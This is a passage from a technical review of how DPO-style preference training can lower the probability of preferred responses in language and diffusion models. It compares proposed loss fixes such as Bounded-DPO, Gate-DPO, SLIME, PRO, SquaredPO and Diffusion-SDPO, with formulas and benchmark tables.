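Razin and colleagues then tested how displacement can affect safety-trained models. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, they generated two responses from the model and used another model to classify each as a refusal or not. If exactly one response was a refusal, they labeled it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose the preferred response.

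DPO reduced refusals, although it was meant to increase them. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training did not also aim to make the models more helpful.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other, much as it did with "Never" and "No", and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. The models had written all these responses themselves, so training on a model's own responses doesn't reliably prevent displacement.

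Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by removing pairs of similar responses. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the rates. Adding supervised training on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the rates more. Another set of responses, written by various models and labelled by people, caused no displacement even without filtering.

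Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate, so both contributed. In this experiment, the judge's labels would probably have been enough to identify many of the bad pairs without CHES, but most preference datasets have no such labels.

Filtering this strictly uses very little of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information about which response is better. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES helps in general instruction following, where DPO often works well and much of the displacement may be benign.

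## Which changes to the loss keep preferred responses likely, and do they improve the model?

Displacement depends on how strongly training pushes each response and how much their gradients overlap. Suppose a loss pushes the preferred response's log-probability up with weight $a$ and the rejected one's down with weight $b$. A small training step then changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to

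$$a\,\|g_w\|^2 - b\; g_w \cdot g_l,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. DPO uses equal weights. To stop the preferred response from falling, a new loss can make $b$ smaller or $a$ larger. In the example with the answers No, Never and Yes, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 0.01 and the inner product is 0.11. "No" therefore becomes less likely at the start unless the push on "Never" is less than one eleventh of the push on "No".

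### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Bounded-DPO, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture. A fraction $\lambda$ comes from the trained model and the rest from the reference model. Let $k_w$ and $k_l$ be how many times more likely the preferred and rejected responses are than under the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

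$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{k_w}{\lambda k_l + 1-\lambda}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is DPO, and with $\lambda = 0$ the rejected response drops out of the loss. Since $k_l$ can't be negative, the denominator never goes below $1-\lambda$. At the recommended $\lambda = 0.5$, making the rejected response less likely can therefore add at most 0.69 nats to the margin, while in DPO it can add any amount.

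This gives the preferred response a floor. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$. As long as the loss on the pair doesn't rise above that, the fraction must be at least 1, so

$$k_w \;\ge\; \lambda k_l + 1 - \lambda \;\ge\; 1-\lambda.$$

Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one, and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the rejected response's probability falls to 0.02, the preferred response's probability must stay at 0.24 or above. If the rejected response's probability falls to zero, that minimum is 0.2. Under DPO, the two minimums are 0.08 and zero.

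Cho and colleagues prove this for a single pair whose loss falls at every step. With many pairs, the floor holds only for the average. Because the loss is convex in the log-ratio, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses can't fall below $\log(1-\lambda)$ while the average loss stays below $\log 2$. But with two pairs and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of one preferred response can fall to about a hundred-thousandth of its reference value if the other preferred response becomes vastly more likely.

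At $\lambda = 0.5$, the push on the rejected response starts half as strong as the push on the preferred one. It is 12% as strong once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 2 nats, and 0.7% as strong after 5 nats. Bounded-DPO therefore soon trains on effectively the preferred response alone, with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more likely.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push according to how unlikely the rejected response is now, rather than how far it has fallen. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate $g$:

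$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log k_w - g\,\log k_l]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s-\tau)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of the rejected response's tokens, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.1. The gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.08 at $s = 0.05$. A second version sets $s$ to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ to 0.005, and its gate never falls below 0.44. Training treats the gate as a constant when computing the gradient.

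A rejected response that was very unlikely from the start therefore gets only a weak push from the first step. The squeezing effect does most harm with such responses. The gate also delays saturation. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability hasn't changed and the rejected one's has fallen by 50 nats, with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's weight on the preferred response is then 0.7% of $\beta$. With the first gate almost closed, the weight is still 49% of $\beta$.

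The table shows changes in log-probability after training Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic-HH conversation dataset. Cal-DPO, an older method, adds a squared penalty to DPO that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets of one half and minus one half.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
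| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, typical token | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gate-DPO removed the displacement, making the preferred responses more likely with all four models on both datasets. Cal-DPO nearly removed it without gating. With LLaMA-7B, DPO itself caused little or no displacement, because it barely changed the preferred responses' probability on one dataset and raised it on the other.

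The evidence that gating improves answers is weak. Two AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in all 32 of Mouiche and Bahi's comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But all 32 comparisons used the same 30 prompts, and a win rate over 30 prompts has a standard error of about 9 points. Mouiche and Bahi also ran no standard benchmarks.

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, go further and push rejected tokens back up when they become too unlikely. SLIME has no reference model. Let $\bar\ell_w$ be the average log-probability of the preferred response's tokens, $\pi_t$ the probability of a token in the rejected response, and $d$ the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities. With the published settings, the loss is

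$$-0.1\,\bar\ell_w \;+\; 0.1\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\log\!\Big(1+\frac{0.29}{\pi_t}\Big)^{2.5}\right] \;+\; \max(0,\,1.5-d)\;\sigma\big(-2.5\,(d-1)\big),$$

where the power applies to the whole logarithm. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the preferred response. The second adds 0.2 for a rejected token with a probability of 10%, 2.1 at 1% and 7.6 at 0.1%. The third pushes the two responses apart until $d$ reaches 1.5. No term can be negative, so the loss is bounded below. Neither response can vanish without raising it, because the first two terms grow without limit as the probabilities go to zero.

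However, the second and third terms conflict. At a difference of 1.5, the preferred response's tokens are typically 4.5 times as likely as the rejected response's. Since no probability exceeds one, the rejected tokens must then have a typical probability below 22%, and the second term pushes probabilities that low back up. Many pairs of fluent responses probably never reach the target difference.

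Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score followed by the Arena-Hard score.

| Model | Supervised only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

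SLIME has the highest MT-Bench score on all three models, but DPO beats it on Arena-Hard with Llama. The experiments used one random seed and the same fixed settings for DPO and SimPO on every model, so better-tuned baselines might close the gap.

The supervised term seems to account for most of the gain over DPO. Without it, Gemma's MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Without the penalty on unlikely tokens, the score fell to 5.74. That smaller drop may be noise, because changing the penalty's exponent from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the score about as much, to 5.76 and 5.66.

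### Anchoring the preferred response

The supervised term also works as a simple addition to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Meta used such a term for Llama 3.1 and Nvidia for Nemotron, according to *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024). The term also limits how far the log-probability of preferred responses can fall. The DPO part of the loss starts at $\log 2$ and can't go below zero, so it can offset a rise of at most $\log 2$ in the added term. While the total loss stays below its starting value, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses is therefore at least $-(\log 2)/\alpha$. For a single pair with $\alpha = 1$, the preferred response keeps at least half its reference probability, the same floor as in Bounded-DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the floor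 is about a thousandth of the reference probability, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it is about $10^{-30}$ of it.

The drawback is that the supervised push has a constant weight while DPO's fades. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, both common values, the supervised push on the preferred response starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's. Cho and colleagues warn that a large $\alpha$ turns preference training into supervised training, which moves the model away from its reference and risks overfitting, while a small $\alpha$ does not fix DPO's problem.

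DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log k_w - \log k_l - c\,\max(0, -\log k_w)]\big).$$

With the original setting of $c = 5$, the push on the preferred response becomes six times as strong once $k_w$ is below 1. This doesn't set a fixed lower limit on the preferred response's log-probability, which can fall by up to one sixth as much as the rejected response's while the loss on the pair stays no higher than its starting value. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 60 nats, the preferred response's can still fall by 10.

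Cho and colleagues first compared these losses under extreme conditions, training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO made both preferred and rejected responses less likely. The other three losses made preferred responses more likely, and the loss with the supervised term brought their probability close to 100%. When asked to solve $x^2 + 3 = 12$, the model trained with DPO repeated one line, and the one trained with the supervised term wrote meaningless fractions. The DPO-Positive model answered 0.8, and the Bounded-DPO model answered 3 or −3.

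Normal training produced much smaller differences. The table shows scores on IFEval after training on UltraFeedback, and on GSM8K after training on UltraInteract.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

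Each method's results use the better of two learning rates and the best number of epochs for that method, but $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $c$ stayed at standard values. Each result comes from a single run. On IFEval's strictest measure, Bounded-DPO beat DPO by 14 prompts out of 541 at both model sizes, so a second run could change the ranking.

### Constraining both probabilities

Asadi and colleagues blame displacement on having one equation for two unknown probabilities, so their method, C-3DPO, adds a second equation. One version requires the log-ratios of the two responses to sum to zero. Another keeps the sum of the two probabilities at its reference value. Either way, the two probabilities can't both fall, so a positive margin means the preferred response has become more likely.

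The versions differ in how the margin can grow. If the log-ratios sum to zero, the preferred response contributes half of the margin. If the two responses' total probability is fixed, the preferred response can gain at most the probability the rejected one had. When both have equal reference probabilities, the preferred response's probability can therefore at most double, which adds 0.69 nats to the margin, and the rest must come from lowering the rejected response's probability.

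In practice, training doesn't enforce either equation. The logarithmic version adds a penalty to DPO,

$$\mu\,(\log k_w + \log k_l)^2, \qquad \mu = 0.0002.$$

If both responses lose 10 nats each, the penalty is 0.08, and if they lose 50 each, it is 2. The penalty is also 0.08 if the preferred response gains 20 nats and the rejected one doesn't change, even though that isn't a failure.

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare answers to 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic versions did better against DPO than those that fix total probability. They also scored higher than DPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Positive on MT-Bench, though the paper only plots these scores and doesn't list them. Every version used the same untuned value of $\mu$.

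Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from the DPO loss itself and split it into two parts. For a single pair with scaled margin $t$, the split is

$$-\log\sigma(t) = -\frac{t}{2} + R(t) + \log 2, \qquad R(t) = \log\cosh\frac{t}{2}.$$

The first part is the unbounded linear loss. The second, $R$, is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(t)$. It is lowest at $t = 0$ and doesn't depend on which response people preferred. For large $t$, the two parts cancel almost exactly, so DPO's loss approaches zero.

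Multiplying $R$ by $\gamma$ shows how close DPO is to being unbounded. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives DPO, but for any $\gamma$ below 1 the loss has no lower bound. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss reaches its minimum at a margin of $t = 1.1$, which is where DPO would settle if annotators split 75–25.

$R$ doesn't depend on labels, so training could apply it to any two responses, including ones that nobody compared. DPO applies it only to the labelled pair, so both responses can become less likely together. Guo and colleagues show that applying it to every possible pair would prevent this. Since that is impossible to compute, their method (PRO) treats all the unseen responses to a prompt as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the probabilities of the labelled responses. If both labelled responses become less likely, the hyper response becomes more likely, which widens the gap between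 it and each of them and increases $R$.

For one setting of PRO, this amounts to adding artificial ties to DPO. Each labelled response is also compared with the hyper response, and the comparison is scored as a tie. Long responses are so unlikely that the hyper response's probability stays close to one throughout training. Its implicit reward therefore stays close to zero, and the ties pull each labelled response's implicit reward towards zero too. If the hyper response gets half of the regulariser's sampling weight and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the preferred response's log-probability has risen by 5.3 nats and the rejected response's has fallen by 5.3.

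The general guarantee requires a regulariser strong enough for an optimum to exist and a model that can set each response's probability freely. The optimum then multiplies the reference model's probability for every unseen response by the same factor, for the preferred response by a larger factor, and for the rejected response by a smaller one. With one pair per prompt, the preferred response must become more likely than under the reference model, because the probabilities add up to one.

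The table shows results for a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-adjusted win rates in percent.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 | 43.5 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 | 41.0 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 | 42.4 |
| PRO, on pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 | 43.8 |

This is the fairest of these comparisons because Guo and colleagues tried the same range of $\beta$ for every method and reported each method's best result. PRO's lead over the best alternative is small except on IFEval.

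Guo and colleagues also tested training almost entirely on bad responses. After they removed 99% of the good responses from Anthropic-HH, KTO's win rate with Pythia-6.9B was 22.6% and PRO's was 5.6%, and both models produced repetitive or meaningless text. Increasing $\beta$ up to a hundredfold didn't solve the problem. Making PRO's regulariser seven times as strong raised its win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it achieved on the full dataset. They suspect that the first PRO run over-optimised on too little data. The regulariser in that run may also have been too weak for the loss to have a minimum.

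Pipano and colleagues change the penalty from which DPO follows. The 37% cap that they derived for responses in the dataset comes from the function $k\log k$ in the KL divergence, which is lowest at $k = 1/e$. They prove that a function must have its lowest point at $k = 1$ or above to avoid such a cap below the reference probability. Their choice is $\tfrac12(\log k)^2$, which isn't convex but still leads to a usable loss. The loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with a different implicit reward:

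$$\beta\,\frac{\log k}{k} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \beta\log k.$$

For a response that has lost 5 nats, this is $-742\beta$ instead of $-5\beta$. If $\beta = 0.01$, as in the experiments, and the preferred response is still at its reference probability, the push on the rejected response first grows to just over 70 times DPO's. By the time the rejected response has lost 6 nats, the push has practically disappeared, whereas DPO's would have weakened by only 3%. SquaredPO therefore saturates early, and the probabilities of both responses stop changing.

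The new reward peaks when a response is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as under the reference model, then falls. As a side effect, training lowers the probability of a preferred response once its log-probability is more than 1 nat above the reference, and would raise the probability of a rejected response further if it ever got that high.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's. χPO is another DPO variant with a modified penalty, which is lowest at $k = 0.57$.

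| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO withstands long training much better than DPO, but its 51% win rate means that its summaries were hardly better than the untrained model's. Preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, though the drop was smaller than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. After one epoch, the two methods scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The settings were standard for DPO and were not tuned for SquaredPO.

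The gains reported for Bounded-DPO, Gate-DPO, SLIME, C-3DPO, PRO and SquaredPO all come from experiments by each method's inventors, and none of the main comparisons compares two of these six methods. DPO-Positive and the supervised term also have results from another group, but these are mixed.

### What happens when the responses share a parameter

The example with No, Never and Yes is a hard test for all these losses, because the model has only one adjustable number. The table shows where training would settle with $\beta = 0.1$ and the published settings where available.

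| Loss | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes (not shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DPO | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 1 |
| SquaredPO | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 1 |
| C-3DPO, logarithmic penalty | 0.0006 | practically 0 | 0.999 |
| PRO, half the weight on unseen responses | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| DPO with supervised term, α = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
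| Gate-DPO, typical token | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| SLIME | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| DPO with supervised term, α = 1 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Bounded-DPO does not fall below its floor of 0.40, but it doesn't prevent displacement. PRO's guarantee fails because the model can't set each probability freely. C-3DPO's penalty suits long responses with large log-ratios and is far too weak for single words. SquaredPO drifts in the same direction as DPO. This is consistent with its theory, because Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient.

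The only losses that keep "No" at about its original probability also make "Never" more likely. SLIME does this because "No" starts out eight times as likely as "Never". That ratio already exceeds SLIME's target, so nothing pushes "Never" down. When a network can't separate two responses, changing the loss can limit the damage but can't teach the network the preference. Removing such pairs from the data, as Razin and colleagues did, may work better.

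### Are more likely preferred responses better?

All these methods are based on the assumption that a good model should keep the preferred responses likely, but the theory behind DPO doesn't require this. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1, 0 and 3, and the dataset compares only the first two. With $\beta = 1$, the model that maximises reward under the KL penalty gives them probabilities of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The probability of the preferred response falls from about 0.33 to 0.11 because the third response has a higher reward.

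DPO's loss for this ideal model is 0.31, well below the starting value of 0.69. Bounded-DPO's loss is 0.97, higher than its loss for the untrained model. DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term at $\alpha = 1$ also give the ideal model a higher loss than the untrained one. These three losses discourage shifting probability to unseen responses, whether those responses are good or bad.

Shi and colleagues tested which of the two matters more by training Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. At regular checkpoints, they measured the average log-probability of preferred responses from held-out data. They compared this with how well the model's own answers to 433 prompts scored on a reward model against other models' answers.

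Models that assigned higher likelihood to preferred responses did not reliably give better answers. A quadratic curve fit the results with about 25% less error than a straight line. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but an improvement of that size suggests that answer quality doesn't simply rise with likelihood. The best answers also didn't always come from the models that combined the most likely preferred responses with the least likely rejected ones. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two likelihoods were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

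The effect depended on the task. Models that gave preferred responses a higher probability were better at recalling facts. Those that gave them a slightly lower probability produced more varied output and better answers to open-ended prompts. Shi and colleagues explain this second result as probability moving from the preferred response in the training data to other sensible wordings.

They suggest two warning signs that the shift has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in the entropy of these tokens while the preferred responses keep losing probability. Entropy rises while probability spreads over reasonable alternatives, so a fall means that other tokens are taking over. The second is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random. A developer could use these measures to decide when to stop training, without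 changing the loss.

This study compares models that differ in more than the likelihood of their preferred responses, so it can't show that likelihood caused the differences. It also relies on a reward model, which isn't the same as a human judge. But later experiments mostly fit its conclusion. Asadi and colleagues report that raising the preferred response's probability doesn't always give the best model, and that the best results usually involve making some unseen responses more likely. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the supervised term raised the preferred responses' probability the most during the 100-epoch run but gave the lowest GSM8K score in normal training. DPO-Positive also scored slightly below DPO on IFEval with the 7-billion-parameter model.

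Other results suggest that keeping preferred responses likely helps. Removing the supervised term from SLIME hurt Gemma's performance more than any other change to the loss. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, DPO did much worse on IFEval than NCA and PRO, both of which make preferred responses more likely. But DPO beat NCA on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, so the benefit depends on what the benchmark measures.

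Training length also seems to matter. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred summaries more than SquaredPO did from the first epoch, but its win rate after that epoch was no worse than SquaredPO's. By the fourth epoch, DPO's win rate had fallen by 17 points, while SquaredPO's had not fallen. A moderate fall in the preferred responses' probability appears harmless in many chat and summarisation tasks, but a large and continuing fall often accompanies a worse model. This is a good reason to limit the fall or stop training earlier, but not to make the preferred responses as likely as possible.

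## What stops diffusion DPO from raising the rejected image's error without limit?

The loss itself does very little to stop it. The logistic function in Diffusion-DPO depends only on the gap between the change in the preferred image's error and the change in the rejected image's. With the constant $K$ at a typical 2,500, the gradient from a pair nearly vanishes once the rejected error has risen by 0.002 while the preferred error hasn't moved. But the loss is the same if the preferred error has risen by 0.5 and the rejected error by 0.502, and a model that far off would generate very poor images.

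### Both errors rise

*Diffusion-SDPO* tracked the errors on the preferred and rejected images while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, on the preference dataset Pick-a-Pic. The gap between the errors widened as intended, but both errors rose, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. In longer runs, scores from automatic judges rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

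In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) found the same with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Their preferred samples were real videos, and the rejected ones were videos the model generated of the same scenes. The DPO loss dropped abruptly, and the errors on both kinds of sample jumped during the same steps. Video quality kept falling afterwards, and a blurry grid pattern spread over the frames.

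Overlap between gradients, which causes likelihood displacement in language models, explains this better than the account Du and colleagues give. Raising the rejected image's error changes parameters that the preferred image's prediction also uses, so if the two gradients point in similar directions, the preferred image's error rises too. Du and colleagues instead treat an unconstrained update as a random new prediction. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point in a large ball lies further from the target than the current prediction does, so a random move nearly always increases the error. This argument doesn't carry over to gradient steps because they aren't random.

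### How a video model can unlearn real footage

Overlap is greatest when the two samples are nearly the same. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs by adding noise to a real video and having the model remove it, then repeating this with different noise. Both results keep the layout and motion of the original and differ in details such as a deformed hand. The pairs were meant to remove a bias in annotation. Annotators comparing two independently generated videos tend to choose the one with less movement, because it has fewer visible flaws.

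Large parts of both videos then match the real footage. One might expect the two error terms to cancel there, but the flaw in the rejected video also disturbs the model's predictions in the parts that are fine. Suppose a shared pixel has the same target in both videos, and the prediction misses it by 0.30 in the preferred video and by 0.33 in the rejected one. If an update moves both predictions further from the target by $s$, the difference of squared errors becomes

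$$(0.30+s)^2 - (0.33+s)^2 = -0.0189 - 0.06\,s.$$

This falls as long as $s$ grows, so training makes the model worse at predicting a pixel that nobody objected to. Using the same noise for both samples, as the original Diffusion-DPO code does, makes the effect more consistent from step to step.

Wu, Kag and colleagues checked the premise with the image model Flux-dev. They took 5,195 real photographs and blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each. The model's error was higher for the blurred version even outside the patch, and the difference grew with the strength of the blur. They measured these errors before any preference training, so the result shows that the conditions for unlearning exist, but not how much a model unlearns.

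The cost in their video experiments was modest. The table gives scores from VisionReward, a model trained on human judgements of videos.

| Training | Visual quality | Text alignment | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.192 | 0.770 | 0.680 |
| DPO, independent videos | 0.371 | 0.867 | 0.535 |
| DPO, similar videos | 0.341 | 0.843 | 0.652 |
| DenseDPO | 0.376 | 0.863 | 0.680 |

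DPO on similar videos still improved the model a great deal. It fell a little short of ordinary DPO, which may also be because similar videos give the model less variety to learn from. DenseDPO uses the similar pairs but has annotators label each second separately, and it drops tied seconds. In more than 60% of the pairs, annotators preferred one video for some seconds and the other video for others. Dropping tied seconds removes some of the shared footage from the loss, but any shared background in the remaining seconds stays in.

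A model can reach a low DPO loss without making better videos. This happened quickly in a failed variant where the two videos in each pair had started from different amounts of noise. Wu, Kag and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level instead of the videos' flaws.

### Scaling down the rejected gradient

*Diffusion-SDPO* weakens the push on the rejected image just enough to protect the preferred one. Let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's parameters, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on the rejected one. The condition is the same as for log-probabilities in language models. If $G_w\cdot G_l$ is zero or negative, a small step can't raise the preferred image's error, whatever $\lambda$ is. If it is positive, the error doesn't rise as long as

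$$\lambda \le \frac{\|G_w\|^2}{G_w\cdot G_l}.$$

Computing this ratio requires both full gradients, which made a training step take 314 seconds instead of 183. The method therefore replaces them with $g_w$ and $g_l$, the gradients with respect to the network's output. For a squared error these are simply the prediction minus the target, which training computes anyway. The weight becomes

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l},$$

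which the method limits to between 0 and 1, and sets to 1 when the inner product isn't positive. The constant $\mu$ is a safety margin. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 0.10 and the inner product is 0.08. With $\mu = 0.9$, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, $\lambda$ is 0.125. With $\mu = 0.6$, the setting for the larger model SDXL, it is 0.5.

This also removes some of the runaway growth. The push on a rejected prediction normally gets stronger as its error grows, but if $g_l$ points the same way as $g_w$ and becomes ten times longer, $\lambda$ becomes ten times smaller and the push stays the same. But if $g_l$ is at right angles to $g_w$, $\lambda$ is 1 and the method has no effect. The method therefore protects the preferred image but does not limit the rejected image's error.

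The guarantee also holds only for very small steps and for one pair at a time, whereas a batch contained 2,048 pairs that all update the same parameters. And two output gradients can look unrelated even when the parameter gradients overlap, because the images enter the network as different inputs. The margin $\mu$ has to compensate for that difference, and its value is chosen by tuning.

The method worked well in practice. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the error on preferred images fell early and stayed low, while the error on rejected images also fell, but by less. The next table compares average scores from HPS V2 and ImageReward, two models that predict which images people prefer.

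| Training | SD 1.5, HPS V2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS V2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2697 | −0.05 | 0.2900 | 0.90 |
| Supervised, preferred images only | 0.2838 | 0.66 | 0.2883 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2743 | 0.17 | 0.2927 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with scaling | 0.2827 | 0.62 | 0.2938 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised training on the preferred images does slightly better than the scaled method on both measures. The two methods are nearly the same when the rejected gradient is cut to about a tenth, so this result is stronger evidence that rejected images can do harm than that they are useful. The SDXL results are better evidence for keeping them. Supervised training made that model worse, probably because many of the preferred images were no better than its own. Both versions of DPO improved it, though the scaling added little.

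The scaled version helped more on Ovis-U1, a model with 3.6 billion parameters that generates and edits images. Plain DPO barely changed the model's HPS V2 score (0.2986 to 0.2997), while the scaled version raised it to 0.3082.

Adapting $\lambda$ to each pair seems to matter less than making it small. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a constant $\lambda$ achieved about 70% of the adaptive version's improvement over Diffusion-DPO on HPS V2.

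### Adding a supervised loss

Du and colleagues leave the rejected gradient alone and strengthen the preferred one. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) + r\,e_w,$$

where $e_w$ is the squared error on the preferred video and $\beta = 500$ plays the part of $K$. As in the language-model version, a fixed $r$ limits the damage: the average preferred error can rise by at most $(\log 2)/r$ while the total loss stays below its starting value. That is 0.028 for $r = 25$ and 0.0055 for $r = 125$. For comparison, DPO's own push has almost vanished at a gap of 0.01.

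The experiments fit these numbers quite well. With $r = 25$, training was as unstable as plain DPO and quality kept falling. With $r = 50$, quality fluctuated but did not get worse. With $r$ at 125 or above, training was smooth and the preferred image's error ended below its original level.

Du and colleagues recommend a moving value for $r$, equal to DPO's current gradient weight. The supervised term then shrinks along with that weight, although they justify the term as supervision that persists when the weight shrinks. The recommended version gives the preferred video's gradient twice the weight of the rejected one's at every step. This is the same direction as a constant $\lambda$ of 0.5 in the notation of *Diffusion-SDPO*. Du and colleagues' other settings correspond to other constants.

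| Supervised weight r | Equivalent λ | Training on Wan2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 1 | Errors jump, quality keeps falling |
| One fifth of DPO's weight | 0.83 | Errors jump, quality keeps falling |
| Half of DPO's weight | 0.67 | Some fluctuation, quality roughly level |
| Equal to DPO's weight | 0.5 | Smooth, quality improves |
| Twice DPO's weight | 0.33 | Smooth, quality improves |

When the models were trained on scenes of human activity, human raters preferred the visual quality of the regularised model's video in 262 of 495 comparisons and that of plain DPO's in 129. On a more varied dataset, they preferred the regularised model's video in 169 comparisons and plain DPO's in 99, with 232 ties.

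The supervised term also affects how much the videos move. On the varied dataset, supervised training alone reduced the share of videos with substantial motion from 68% to 59%, while the combined loss kept it at 67%. When the model generated videos from text alone, plain DPO raised this share from 34% to 50%, but the combined loss raised it only to 41%, the same as supervised training. In that setting, the supervised term added stability but removed more than half of DPO's gain in motion.

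The training setup also limited the error in all these runs. Du and colleagues trained only small low-rank additions to the network's weights (LoRA), because training all the parameters often made the model collapse into flicker, grid patterns or solid blue frames. Wu, Kag and colleagues also had to use LoRA and stop training early, and they say DPO is much more stable for language models.

### Capping the rejected error

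A more direct answer is to stop rewarding the error once it has risen far enough. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, did this for diffusion models that control robots. Let $\Delta^w$ be the fall in error on preferred movements and $\Delta^l$ the rise in error on rejected ones. Their version of the loss is

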